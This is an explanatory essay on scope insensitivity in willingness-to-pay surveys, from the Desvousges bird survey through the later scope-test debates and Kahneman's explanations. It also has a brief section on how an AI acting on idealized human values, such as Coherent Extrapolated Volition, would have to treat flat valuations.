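# Scope insensitivity: a bias to correct or an expression of symbolic value?

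## What is scope insensitivity, and what are the two readings of it?

Scope insensitivity means that what people pay, or say they would pay, for something rises little or not at all with the quantity they get. The standard example comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). The researchers asked three groups of American shoppers what their households would pay each year to stop migrating ducks and geese from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

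The three sums look odd side by side, and people disagree about how to interpret them. On one view, the shoppers made a mistake that they would want to correct if someone pointed it out. On another, they correctly reported roughly how much they care about wildlife. The disagreement matters whenever people use answers like these to make decisions. For decades that meant cost-benefit analysis and lawsuits over oil spills. It now also includes proposals for AI systems that would act on what people would want on reflection.

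### Putting a price on birds nobody will see

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person says they would pay, or does pay, for a good. It is the preferred measure of a policy's benefits in the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024). WTP reflects people's own trade-offs between wealth and other benefits, and because it is in dollars, an analyst can subtract the policy's costs from it.

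Economists can work out willingness to pay (WTP) for bread or petrol from what people buy. Nobody sells the survival of ducks in Texas, so economists use contingent valuation, which the OECD describes as a survey method in which respondents state directly what they would pay for a hypothetical change in a good that has no market. In the bird survey, the researchers described a possible federal rule that would require owners of oil ponds to cover them with wire netting. They warned that oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers through higher prices, then asked each shopper for the most their household would accept paying per year in such price increases.

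The shoppers lived near Atlanta and the ponds were in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico, so most of the shoppers would never see or hunt the birds. The researchers wanted this because they were studying nonuse value, the value people place on something they will never use or visit. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, calls it passive use value and explains why it is hard to observe. A person who is glad that a distant wilderness exists need not buy anything, travel anywhere or move house, so market data don't capture the value. It can still be large. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, Carson and others estimated for the state that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill. A separate estimate of the recreation lost in Prince William Sound came to $4 million. The bird survey came out of the same dispute, but its researchers were hired by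 Exxon to examine whether surveys of this kind work.

Carson counts thousands of contingent valuation studies in more than 130 countries, and points out that an analyst who leaves nonuse value out of a cost-benefit calculation has in effect set it at zero. Critics reply that respondents ignore what the survey offers them. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, describes this as their central claim, especially that people will not pay more for more of the same good. Researchers check this with a scope test, which compares what people would pay for a smaller and a larger amount of the good.

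### How flat is flat?

A scope test can check whether WTP rises at all with the quantity of a good, or whether it rises in proportion. Desvousges and colleagues checked only whether it rises at all, because the economic theory they were testing holds that more of a good is worth more. The theory does not imply that a hundred times as many birds are worth a hundred times as much. Readers who see the three averages for the first time often have the second, much stricter standard in mind.

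Scope elasticity is the percentage rise in willingness to pay (WTP) for a one per cent rise in quantity. In *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021) explain that an elasticity of 0 means quantity has no effect on WTP, and 1 means WTP rises in proportion to quantity. An elasticity of 0.4 means that a 10 per cent increase in quantity raises WTP by 4 per cent.

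For a change as big as the one in the bird survey, the convenient version uses logarithms:

scope elasticity = ln(WTP₂ / WTP₁) ÷ ln(Q₂ / Q₁)

Here Q is the number of birds. Going from 2,000 to 200,000 birds gives ln(88/80) ÷ ln(100), which is 0.095 ÷ 4.605, or about 0.02. Dugstad and colleagues use a midpoint formula, which measures each change against the average of its start and end values and gives about 0.05 for the same birds. The two figures differ because the number of birds increases a hundredfold, but both are close to zero.

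Because the offers barely rose with the number of birds, the implied price per bird fell sharply. It was 4 cents for people who offered $80 for 2,000 birds, and less than a twentieth of a cent for those who offered $88 for 200,000.

### Two readings, and a third possibility

If the shoppers cared about the birds, their answers should have depended on how many would be saved, since saving the last duck does as much good as saving the first. *Scope Insensitivity*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats the flat answers as a failure to account for the number. It attributes this error to valuation by prototype. People picture one exhausted bird with its feathers full of oil, and their feeling about that picture determines how much they will pay, so the number of birds has little effect. Yudkowsky advises thinking with the part of the mind that processes the zeroes in a number.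 The simplest way to do so is the linear repair, which replaces a person's flat valuations with ones that give each additional bird the same value.

The repair makes the value of a rescue proportional to the number of birds, but it doesn't set the price per bird. Scaling up from the $80 answer for 2,000 birds makes 200,000 birds worth $8,000, while scaling down from the $88 answer for 200,000 birds makes 2,000 birds worth 88 cents. People who accept the repair also don't have to be willing to pay $8,000, since each further dollar is harder to spare than the last. The repair concerns how much good a person thinks the rescue does, and willingness to pay tracks that closely only while the sums are small relative to the household's income.

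On the expressive reading, the dollar answers in such surveys express attitudes. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argued that the answers make better sense this way than as economic preferences. Someone who writes down $80 is then showing how strongly they feel about dying wildlife or careless oil companies, in the only units the form allows. The expressive reading adds to this psychological claim that $80 can be the right answer. An act may have symbolic value, which comes from what the act stands for or expresses rather than what it causes, and this need not grow with a quantity. A town that keeps a minute's silence for ten dead miners does not owe a hundred minutes to a thousand. If paying for the netting is a way of standing up for wild birds, it stands for the same thing at 2,000 birds and at 200,000. A person who offers about the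 same sum each time has then made no mistake about the numbers, and multiplying their answer by a hundred would misrepresent what they meant.

This differs from saying that people give because it feels good. Economists use the term "warm glow" for the satisfaction a giver gets from giving itself. Someone might enjoy that feeling and still believe that the size of a gift should depend on the number of birds.

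Value may also rise with the number saved but ever more slowly, which fits neither reading. Most goods behave like this (a second coat is worth less than a first), and someone who cares mainly about keeping a healthy population of ducks might value rescues the same way. Dugstad and colleagues, citing a proof by the economists Amiran and Hagen, note that standard preferences allow any scope elasticity between 0 and 1, including arbitrarily small ones. Preferences are standard in this sense if people will give up less of other things for a little more nature when they already have more of it. The table compares the survey's answers with the linear repair and with a curve in which value grows with the square root of the number (an elasticity of 0.5). Both calculations start from $80.

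| Birds saved each year | Average answer | Equal value per bird | Square-root curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $800 | $253 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $8,000 | $800 |

Economic theory does not rule out an elasticity of 0.02, but it is a strange valuation if taken literally. The first 2,000 birds are worth $80 and the next 198,000 are worth $8 in total, so each later bird is worth about a thousandth as much as an earlier one. We cannot tell from the theory whether anybody values birds this way or whether the tiny slope comes from something else.

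### What people do, why they do it, and what they would endorse

Much of the confusion about scope insensitivity comes from treating three questions as one. The behavioural question is how much payments change with quantity, which surveys and records of real donations can answer. The psychological question is why they change so little, and possible answers include the prototype, warm glow and a tight household budget. The question of endorsement is whether people would stand by their flat payments once they understood what they were doing and why.

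Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Suppose a psychologist proved that every shopper had pictured a single oily duck. That would explain the $88, but it would not show that the shopper would want to take it back. People also choose friends and songs by feeling, and mostly do not regret it. The survey answers do not show what anyone would endorse either, because each shopper saw only one of the three numbers and had no chance to compare them. A shopper who saw all three might raise the offer for 200,000 birds, lower the one for 2,000, or leave both unchanged.

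### Idealized values, and why an AI would have to pick

An idealization procedure is a rule for deriving what a person would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge, consistency or reflection. It is meant to answer the question about endorsement systematically. People want such a rule because their actual choices often turn out to be wrong by their own standards. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. To find out what Fred really wants, we imagine which box he would pick if he knew where the diamond was.

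Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of humanity. Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they diverge or contradict themselves. The design is indirect mainly because programmers may be wrong about ethics. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and a fixed list of moral rules would preserve whatever similar mistakes we make today. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a first step, a way of asking humanity what system it would want in its place. More than twenty years later, the forum essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* calls CEV the long-standing proposal for defining human values and says no replacement is widely accepted,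 but doubts that the process would settle on one answer. The essay also says a definition of human values should come with a theory of errors, which would explain when people are wrong about what they value.

Scope insensitivity is a hard case for any theory of errors. Fred's mistake is easy to identify because the diamond is in the other box. The shoppers already knew how many birds were at stake, and more facts about the birds would not settle whether the number should matter. Asking what would make the shoppers more like the people they want to be does not obviously settle it either, since one may want to be less swayed by a single sad picture and another may want to stand up for a cause without considering the numbers.

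An AI that serves idealized values has to take a position on this question, because it has to rank options of different sizes. Suppose it must recommend one of two programmes to households that gave the answers above. The small programme saves 2,000 birds and costs each household $5, while the large one saves 200,000 and costs $60. If the AI treats the stated payments as a correct report of value, the small programme wins, with a net benefit of $75 against $28. If it applies the linear repair, the large one wins, whether it prices a bird at 4 cents or at a twentieth of a cent. The square-root curve also favours the large programme. Dugstad and colleagues conclude more generally that where benefits do not depend on quantity, the right policy choice is the cheapest option.

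Even if the idealized people make the decision, Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers must first choose a working definition of what a person wants. The process may then use that definition to find a better one. Different starting definitions might all lead to the same final definition, or they might lead to different ones, each consistent by its own standards. If the final definitions differ, whoever decides at the start whether a flat payment counts as an error or as a value may also be deciding how much the 200,000th bird is worth.

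## How strong is the evidence that people ignore quantity?

Both readings assume that people's payments stay flat as quantity increases. The usual evidence is the bird survey, which economists have criticised for more than thirty years. Nearly all of that debate is about whether payments rise with quantity at all. There is much clearer evidence that they don't rise in proportion to it.

### Inside the bird survey

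Desvousges and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 1991 at two malls, one in Atlanta's southern suburbs and one in Gainesville, north of the city. Recruiters stopped shoppers and randomly gave each person one of three versions of a booklet. The versions differed only in how many birds were dying. People filled in the booklet on their own in ten to twelve minutes, some on a bench in the mall. About 400 people completed each version.

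The researchers had tested drafts on 199 people. Many participants in the early focus groups estimated what the policy would cost instead of what it was worth to them, so the researchers added a sentence in bold type to prevent this. The sentence may not have worked on everybody. Anyone who still estimated the cost had no reason to write a bigger figure for 200,000 birds, since the ponds and the netting were the same in every version.

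The famous averages also leave out a lot of people. Desvousges and colleagues dropped 350 of the 1,205 answers, or 29 per cent. In 206 cases the shopper had not given a number. Another 95 people wrote $0 but gave a reason, such as that the oil companies should pay, which the researchers took as a protest against the question. They also removed 18 answers that were implausibly large for the household's income or in absolute terms, and 31 that a statistical procedure picked out as outliers. That left the following:

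| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 288 | 286 | 281 |
| Mean | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| Median | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Standard deviation | $187 | $132 | $166 |

The median is the better guide to the typical shopper, and it did not change, though a small shift might not show up in it because people like round numbers. The means depend heavily on a few people who offered $1,000 or so, which is why the standard deviations are roughly twice the means.

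With that much spread, we can conclude little from the $8 gap between the groups asked about the fewest and the most birds. A rough calculation from the table gives a margin of error of about $29 either way, so the true gap could be zero or as much as $37. Desvousges and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in a footnote. After they adjusted for differences between respondents, such as age and whether they hunted, the means became $59, $59 and $71. They estimated that these gaps would have been statistically significant with samples of about 1,000 and 700 people, at least double the size of their groups. A second statistical model gave about $80 for both of the smaller numbers of birds and $123 for 200,000, a difference on the edge of significance. The researchers preferred the first model because it fitted the answers better.

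So the survey cannot show that people would pay nothing extra for the other 198,000 birds. But it does show that the amount they would pay is far from proportional to the number of birds. Even a gap of $37 would mean paying less than 50% more for a hundred times as many birds.

### Percentages, outliers and a repeat

The best-known criticism concerns the wording. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that the booklets also gave the deaths as a share of the waterfowl population: "much less than 1 percent" for 2,000 birds, "less than 1 percent" for 20,000 and "about 2 percent" for 200,000. A shopper who went by the percentage would have seen a small problem in every version. The researchers had included the percentages because people in the focus groups for an earlier study kept working them out themselves. If many people think about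 wildlife in percentages, they would not have seen a hundredfold difference between the versions.

Carson also looked at the data without the highest and lowest 10 per cent of answers. A line through those figures rises from about $48 to about $64, and the slope is statistically significant, but the trimmed averages still do not rise at every step. Carson, who defends surveys of this kind, concedes that the bird study should probably count as a case of insensitivity.

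Desvousges and colleagues ran a second experiment alongside their bird study, which has had far less attention. They asked some shoppers about a programme to limit the damage from small oil spills, and others about a programme that covered both small and large spills. People who wrote down their own figure offered more, on average, for the smaller programme. Carson objects that the researchers had promised to prevent 90 per cent of the damage from small spills but only 75 per cent from large ones, so the programmes differed in effectiveness as well as size. The answers also depended heavily on the form of the question. When the researchers named a price of $1,000 a year and asked for a yes or no, 34 per cent of people agreed to pay it, but only 3 per cent of those who chose their own figure wrote down that much.

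David Schkade and John Payne repeated the bird survey with the same questionnaire, but had people think aloud while they answered it. Each group had only about 30 people. The mean payments were $84 for 2,000 birds, $62 for 20,000 and $122 for 200,000, and Schkade and Payne found no significant difference between them. Carson objects that their test treated the three groups as unordered categories, ignoring that 200,000 is more than 20,000. When he related the logarithm of each payment to the number of birds, the slope was just about significant. It implies that payments roughly double between 2,000 and 200,000 birds. Leaving out the two largest of the 87 answers also puts the means in the expected order, at $54, $62 and $88, but a result that depends on two people is weak evidence for either side.

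### Wilderness areas and Ontario lakes

In a 1993 study, the economist Peter Diamond and colleagues compared what people said they would pay to keep loggers out of Rocky Mountain wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres, and found no significant difference. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, quote the Diamond study's conclusion that such surveys "are not measuring consumers' economic preferences over environmental amenities".

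Carson and Nicholas Flores reanalysed the same answers with acreage as a quantity. They found that payments rose significantly with size, and they could not reject the hypothesis that payment is strictly proportional to acreage. This result is unusual, but it is weak evidence because the largest area is less than twice the size of the smallest, and the three are different places that people may like for different reasons. Another part of the study provides a better comparison. People offered an average of $29 to protect the Selway-Bitterroot wilderness alone and $79 to protect all 57 areas together. The Selway-Bitterroot makes up about a tenth of the total acreage, so people offered nearly three times as much money for about ten times as much land.

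The oldest claim in this literature is the worst documented. At a workshop in 1984, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman presented a graph from a short telephone survey in Ontario. He argued that people would pay almost as much to protect the lakes of Muskoka, a small part of the province, as to protect all the lakes in Ontario. In 1992 he and Jack Knetsch wrote that the payment for the whole province was "only slightly higher", and other authors later cited this as established fact. Neither publication included a statistical test. Carson read the amounts off the original graph and found that the amount for all of Ontario was about 50 per cent higher than for Muskoka, which is more than "slightly" but still a small difference between a whole province and one district.

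### The scope test becomes a requirement

In 1993 a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) on whether it could rely on such surveys. The panel wanted any survey of nonuse value to pass a scope test with independent samples, in which different people value the smaller and the larger good. The bird survey figured prominently in that decision. William Desvousges, who led the survey, later wrote that he had expected it to pass such a simple test.

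Researchers can also run an internal test, in which they ask the same person about several quantities. People nearly always offer more money for larger quantities in these tests. Critics reply that respondents are only trying to look consistent, and add something for each step without considering its size. Carson's counterexample is a survey about raising the water level of Mono Lake in California, in which respondents were evidently paying attention to what each step would do. They valued the first rise highly and the second even more, but put little value on the third, which would have toppled many of the mineral towers the lake is famous for.

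Independent samples avoid the problem of consistency, but each respondent sees only one quantity. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird survey, wrote in 2010 that respondents in such studies are held to a standard that shoppers never have to meet. Shoppers can see the alternatives and compare them.

The panel's requirement was also less strict than it sounds. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) cites a 1994 addendum in which the panel called a survey unreliable if its estimates are "implausibly unresponsive" to the scale of the damage. The panel warned that a purely statistical test depends "foolishly" on sample size. A difference of $1 will pass such a test if there are enough respondents, while a difference of $40 can fail with 30 per group.

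Carson's 1997 review is the main evidence that survey responses can be sensitive to quantity. He lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups of people offered to pay significantly more for the larger or better good. Nineteen of them concerned goods with substantial nonuse value, where critics thought this sensitivity was least likely to appear. The topics include Canadian farmland, waiting times in the British health service and debris on distant beaches. Carson found only a handful of studies that failed to show the effect, and he blames small samples, poor design, respondents' doubts that the larger programme would happen, or rushed methods such as mall and telephone interviews.

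This is enough to refute the claim that people inevitably ignore quantity, but it is a poor guide to how often surveys pass, because the list contains only passes. Two of those are Carson's own reanalyses of the wilderness study and of Schkade and Payne. Heberlein and colleagues count 22 studies in the same review, with four failures and two mixed results, and suggest that we would question gravity if it failed one time in five. Some surveys passed only after a redesign. One researcher's pilot survey on toxic chemicals in sport fish found no difference between a complete and a partial information programme, but a clearer version did. Carson takes this as evidence that good surveys work. But if researchers revise a survey whenever it fails and stop when it passes, the final pass is weaker evidence than it looks.

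A survey can also pass a scope test without asking anyone to value a large change in quantity. Mullarkey and Bishop (1999), in *Sensitivity to Scope*, asked Wisconsin residents what they would pay to route a new highway around 110 acres of wetland. They told only one group that the state would create replacement wetlands to offset part of the loss. Counting only the amounts that people said they would definitely pay, that group offered $13.68, and the other group, which stood to lose more, offered $20.77. This comparison is a fair test of whether people notice what they are getting, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a hundredfold increase.

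People who care about the number can also fail a scope test if they don't want more of what is offered. Heberlein and colleagues asked property owners in northern Wisconsin what they would pay to increase the local wolf population from 200 to either 300 or 800. The average was $42 for 300 wolves and $40 for 800. One respondent, who had offered $500 for 300 wolves and only $100 for 800, explained afterwards that 800 might cause problems for the wolves and their supporters.

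The results for clean lakes in the same study passed the test, but less convincingly than the averages suggest. On average, people offered $107 to maintain water quality in the four lakes of the Minocqua chain and $260 to maintain it in all of the more than 2,300 lakes in two counties. But only 41 per cent of people offered more for all the lakes than for the four, comparing the answers each person gave in interviews some time apart.

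### More, but how much more?

Both sides cite Carson and Robert Mitchell's study of chlorinated drinking water, in which WTP rose only about fourfold when the risk of death rose about 600-fold. Yudkowsky's essay on scope insensitivity uses it as an example of the bias, while Carson counts it among the studies that pass a scope test. These interpretations are compatible because WTP clearly responded to quantity but rose far less than the risk did.

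Economists increasingly ask how much WTP rises with quantity, rather than whether it rises. John Whitehead (2016) recommended measuring this with scope elasticities. According to Lopes and Kipperberg, he regards an elasticity as plausible if it is significantly above zero, while other researchers have suggested minimums of 0.2 or 0.5. All of these standards are much weaker than proportionality.

Lopes and Kipperberg applied the idea to a survey of 1,400 Norwegians about oil spills in the Lofoten islands. Each person voted on a yearly tax to prevent one of four sizes of spill, described by the number of dead birds and seals, the length of oiled coast and the time until seafood would be safe again. Estimated WTP rose at every step, from 1,086 kroner for a small spill to 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 for a very large one, but only the difference between the smallest and the largest was statistically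 significant. With spill size measured by the length of oiled coast, the elasticity was 0.27 between those two and averaged 0.18 over all pairs. A method that assumes less about how WTP varies between people gave only 0.08 and 0.06.

The Norwegian result also depends on which respondents are included. Lopes and Kipperberg excluded about a quarter of them for giving no reason for their vote that the researchers considered valid. One of the rejected reasons was that the household would pay for all good environmental purposes. We would expect someone who says this to pay the same for a spill of any size, and including the excluded respondents does weaken the effect of spill size. Adjusting for how likely people thought each spill was had the opposite result, raising the elasticity between the smallest and largest spills from 0.27 to 0.41. Some of the apparent insensitivity may therefore come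 from people who doubted the scenario.

Researchers who pool many surveys also find some response to quantity. A meta-analysis by Elena Ojea and Maria Loureiro (2011) suggests that the response is stronger when surveys describe the change in absolute numbers, which fits Carson's complaint about the percentages in the bird survey. In an earlier meta-analysis, Kerry Smith and Laura Osborne found that WTP for clearer air in national parks varied systematically with the size of the improvement. Neither result implies that the response is proportional, and in some cases people seem to stop valuing further increases. In a study of giant panda habitat, people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares, but virtually nothing for an extra hectare once there were 200.

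A recent American survey found people responding to almost everything except area. Christian Vossler and colleagues (2023) surveyed households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins about cleaner rivers and lakes. The Rural Blog (2023) puts the sample at 2,000 households and the proposed taxes at $20 to $750 a year. The researchers graded the condition of the water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extremely degraded. Some plans covered the household's own watershed, some a distant watershed of the same size, and some the whole study region, which is about 25 times larger and includes the household's own watershed. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, reproduce the average WTP per year:

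| Improvement | Own watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every area improves by one level | $316 | $165 | $300 |
| Every area reaches at least Level 3 | $217 | $95 | $207 |
| Every area reaches at least Level 2 | $492 | $225 | $463 |

Households would pay more than twice as much to reach Level 2 as to reach Level 3, and about half as much for a distant watershed as for their own. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, people would also pay more for improvements in their home state, even far from where they live. But they would pay no more for the whole region than for their own watershed. The regional figures are slightly lower, though the differences could easily be chance. The comparison is approximate because people's own watersheds vary in size. Still, the regional plan would clean up the equivalent of about two dozen more watersheds, and people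 did value a distant watershed when it was offered alone.

People may be more sensitive to quantity when programmes are small. The working paper *Measuring Benefits from Spatially-Explicit Surface Water Quality Improvements* finds that analysts can justifiably value small, local water programmes one at a time and add up the results. That would make little sense if people would always pay the same amount regardless of a programme's size.

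The next table compares several of these results using the logarithmic formula for scope elasticity. An elasticity of 0.2 means that people pay about 60 per cent more for ten times the quantity.

| What people were valuing | Increase in quantity | Change in WTP | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Desvousges and colleagues | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Birds, Schkade and Payne | 100 times | 1.4 times | 0.08 |
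| One wilderness area or all 57 | about 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 |
| Wisconsin lakes, Heberlein and colleagues | about 575 times | 2.4 times | 0.14 |
| Risk from chlorinated water | about 600 times | about 4 times | 0.22 |
| Own watershed or whole region, one-level improvement | about 25 times | 0.95 times | −0.02 |

These figures depend on how quantity is measured. A count of lakes treats a pond the same as a ten-mile lake, and respondents may not have been thinking of wilderness in acres. But no reasonable change of units would bring the elasticity for the birds or the watersheds close to 1. Enough surveys detect no increase in willingness to pay that the result needs an explanation, and even when surveys do detect an increase, it is usually far less than proportional to the increase in quantity.

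All of these payments were hypothetical, and people might pay more attention to quantity with their own money at stake. The comparisons between surveys and cash that Boyle cites mostly concern how much people overstate what they would pay. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) reviewed 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones and found a median overstatement of 35 per cent. If people overstate by the same percentage at every quantity, the elasticity does not change. To find out whether real money makes people more sensitive to scope, researchers have to vary the quantity as well as collect the payment.

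## What goes on in people's minds when they give flat answers?

Most research on why payments stay flat also uses hypothetical questions, so its findings apply more to survey answers than to donations. Psychologists and economists have proposed that a shopper might be reacting to a mental picture of one bird, paying for a good feeling, contributing to a fund, failing to feel the difference between large numbers, or choosing a dollar figure that matches how important wildlife seems. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same person, and they have different implications for whether the shopper made a mistake.

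### A picture of one bird

Valuation by prototype is part of a broader theory of judgment. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people judge many kinds of groups by a typical member and neglect the group's size unless something draws their attention to it.

The same pattern appears in judgments that have nothing to do with money. In experiments, people put a hand in painfully cold water or watched unpleasant films, then rated the whole experience. Their ratings depended on how bad a typical moment felt and hardly at all on how long the experience lasted. Adding a period of milder pain at the end even made people rate the episode as less unpleasant, although it contained more pain in total. Similarly, when people draw conclusions from data, they check whether the sample looks like the population and pay little attention to the sample's size.

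The comparison with statistics makes flat answers look like errors because a larger sample is better evidence, but whether 200,000 birds deserve more money than 2,000 is not a statistical question. Kahneman and colleagues assume that the number is relevant, and proponents of the expressive reading dispute that assumption.

When people do notice quantity, they seem to treat it as one more feature of the problem. In unpublished research by Kahneman and Ilana Ritov, people read that a species in a coastal preserve had declined by some percentage, then said how much of a $40 environmental donation they would divert to restoring it. A steeper decline raised the amount by about the same number of dollars for popular species as for unpopular ones. If people were multiplying the value they placed on each animal by the size of the decline, a steeper decline should have added more for the animals they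 valued more.

The main problem with the prototype theory is that it is hard to refute. Kahneman and colleagues call insensitivity in surveys like the bird study inevitable, but they also accept that people respond to quantity when it is prominent and easy to interpret. If a survey passes a scope test, they can therefore say that it drew people's attention to quantity. Their evidence that people form a mental picture is also indirect, because they infer the picture from the story that the shoppers read.

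### Thirty-seven headlines

The more general claim that dollar answers express feelings about a problem has better evidence. For *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1994), Kahneman and Ritov recruited 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum in the summer of 1991. The visitors read short headlines about public problems, each usually followed by a one-sentence remedy. Some said how much they would voluntarily contribute to the remedy. Others rated their support for government action, the satisfaction they would get from contributing, or the importance of the problem. Each person answered only one of these questions, for a selection of the problems.

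Kahneman and Ritov then ranked 37 issues by the average answer to each question (only 19 for satisfaction). The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means two questions put the issues in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| | WTP | Support | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.84 | | |
| Importance | 0.76 | 0.84 | |
| Satisfaction | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

These correlations are close to the highest they could be, because when Kahneman and Ritov repeatedly redrew samples from the WTP answers, the resulting rankings correlated at only 0.87 with each other. The people who rated importance had not read about any remedy. If their ranking still resembles the ranking by WTP, the payments probably depend mostly on the problem and not much on what the money would achieve.

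But we would also expect people with ordinary economic preferences to pay more to solve more important problems, so the correlations alone can't distinguish a preference from an attitude. The study's small experiments are more useful for this. People offered an average of $4.97 to help sea turtles on the Mexican coast, $3.48 to help reptiles there and $2.27 to help lizards. Turtles are reptiles, so the programme for reptiles should be worth at least as much as the one for turtles. Among people who read about 20 leaking toxic waste dumps, the average offer was $21 to clean up four and $20 to clean up all 20.

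Kahneman and Ritov accept that a headline is much less informative than a full valuation survey, and suggest treating their results as a challenge that such surveys have to meet. The amounts people offered were also small, with a median of $1 across all the WTP questions, and many people would give nothing.

### Paying for moral satisfaction

Kahneman and Jack Knetsch (1992) proposed that people who answer these surveys are buying moral satisfaction. *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* (Bishop 2018) describes the experiment behind this idea, a telephone survey of the Vancouver area. One group valued a long list of environmental services, including wildlife protection, air pollution control and disaster preparedness. They then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that share to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group started with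 disaster preparedness, and a third valued only the rescue equipment and personnel.

| Average WTP | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

The groups offered similar amounts for whatever they valued first, with no significant difference between the medians. Rescue equipment was valued at $123 when people considered it first, but at $14 when they reached it by dividing up a larger sum. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that the value of a public good is arbitrary, because it depends on whether people consider the good alone or as part of a package. Carson replies that economic theory predicts the fall, since people value something less when they are already getting similar things. The similarity between the first answers is harder to explain this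 way.

To test their idea, Kahneman and Knetsch asked people how much satisfaction they would get from contributing to various causes. The causes with high satisfaction ratings also attracted the highest payments. Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, objected that they had compared group averages, which may be related even if individuals' own answers are not. Kahneman and colleagues later studied 190 people who gave both dollar answers and ratings, and report a median within-person correlation of 0.51 between the two. That supports a link within individuals, but people rated things like importance and seriousness, so it does not show that they were paying for satisfaction.

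Kahneman and Knetsch took the term "warm glow" from the economist James Andreoni, who was trying to explain donations. If donors cared only about the total that a cause received, they would cut their own gifts by a dollar for every dollar the government gave. Andreoni (1990) assumed instead that people are not indifferent between their own gifts and other people's. We can write the model as:

U = U(x, G, g)

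Here U is how well off the donor is, x is what they spend on themselves, g is their own gift, and G is the total given by everyone, including them. x and g add up to the donor's income, so a larger gift leaves less to spend. A pure altruist cares about x and G. A pure egoist, in Andreoni's terms, cares about x and g, while an impure altruist cares about all three.

Bishop illustrates the difference with donations to protect grizzly bears. Suppose that whenever one person gives, someone else withdraws the same amount, so the bears gain nothing. If the first person is still better off for having given, the benefit is warm glow. Crum and Grossman (2008) found in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* that about 57 per cent of participants donated even though the experimenter cut the charity's money by the amount they gave.

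This shows that warm glow exists, but not that it makes people ignore quantity. Bishop points out that only pure egoists should pay the same for a larger programme. Impure altruists enjoy giving, but they also care about the bears and should pay more to protect more of them. In the bird survey, this second motive would have to be very weak. Suppose each answer was a fixed sum for warm glow plus a constant price per bird. For the answers to be $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000, the warm glow would have to be worth $79.92 and the first 2,000 birds 8 cents. Even if the true gap between the answers was $37, about the most that the survey's margin of error allows, the 2,000 birds would account for only 37 cents.

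Some critics of these surveys use "warm glow" in another sense, suggesting that people enjoy expressing support for a good cause in a survey because it costs them nothing. Bishop calls this the "good feelings" hypothesis and asks why the feelings would run out. People in the first Vancouver group could have had them again by naming a large sum for disaster preparedness, but they allocated it only $29.

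A stronger objection is that people also neglect quantity when buying something for themselves. Morrison (2000), in *Embedding and Substitution in Willingness to Pay*, analysed a British survey about a car safety feature that would protect only the buyer. On average, people offered just 20 per cent more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. Moral satisfaction can't explain this, because nobody was helping a good cause. But the answers were less flat than those for the birds, with a scope elasticity of about 0.17 compared with 0.02, so moral satisfaction might still make answers flatter when a good cause is involved.

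Morrison suggests that each payment has two parts, one for road safety in general and one for the particular safety feature. If the general part is large, tripling the risk reduction will have little effect on the total. Similarly, people may include a general concern for wildlife in their answer to whichever bird question they get.

### Chipping in

People may also hear a valuation question as a request for a donation. Kahneman and Ritov give the example of asking people the most they would contribute to prevent starvation deaths in Africa this year. An economist would want to know the highest cost at which they would still choose to end the famine. But most people would assume that some relief is coming anyway and that their money will pay for a tiny part of it, and then decide how much to give.

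A flat answer makes sense if people treat the question as a request for a donation. Someone who gives $20 to a fund for covering oil ponds might expect the money to buy the same amount of netting whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are at risk. They could care equally about every bird and still give $20 in both cases. Their answer would be neither a mistake about the number nor a symbolic gesture.

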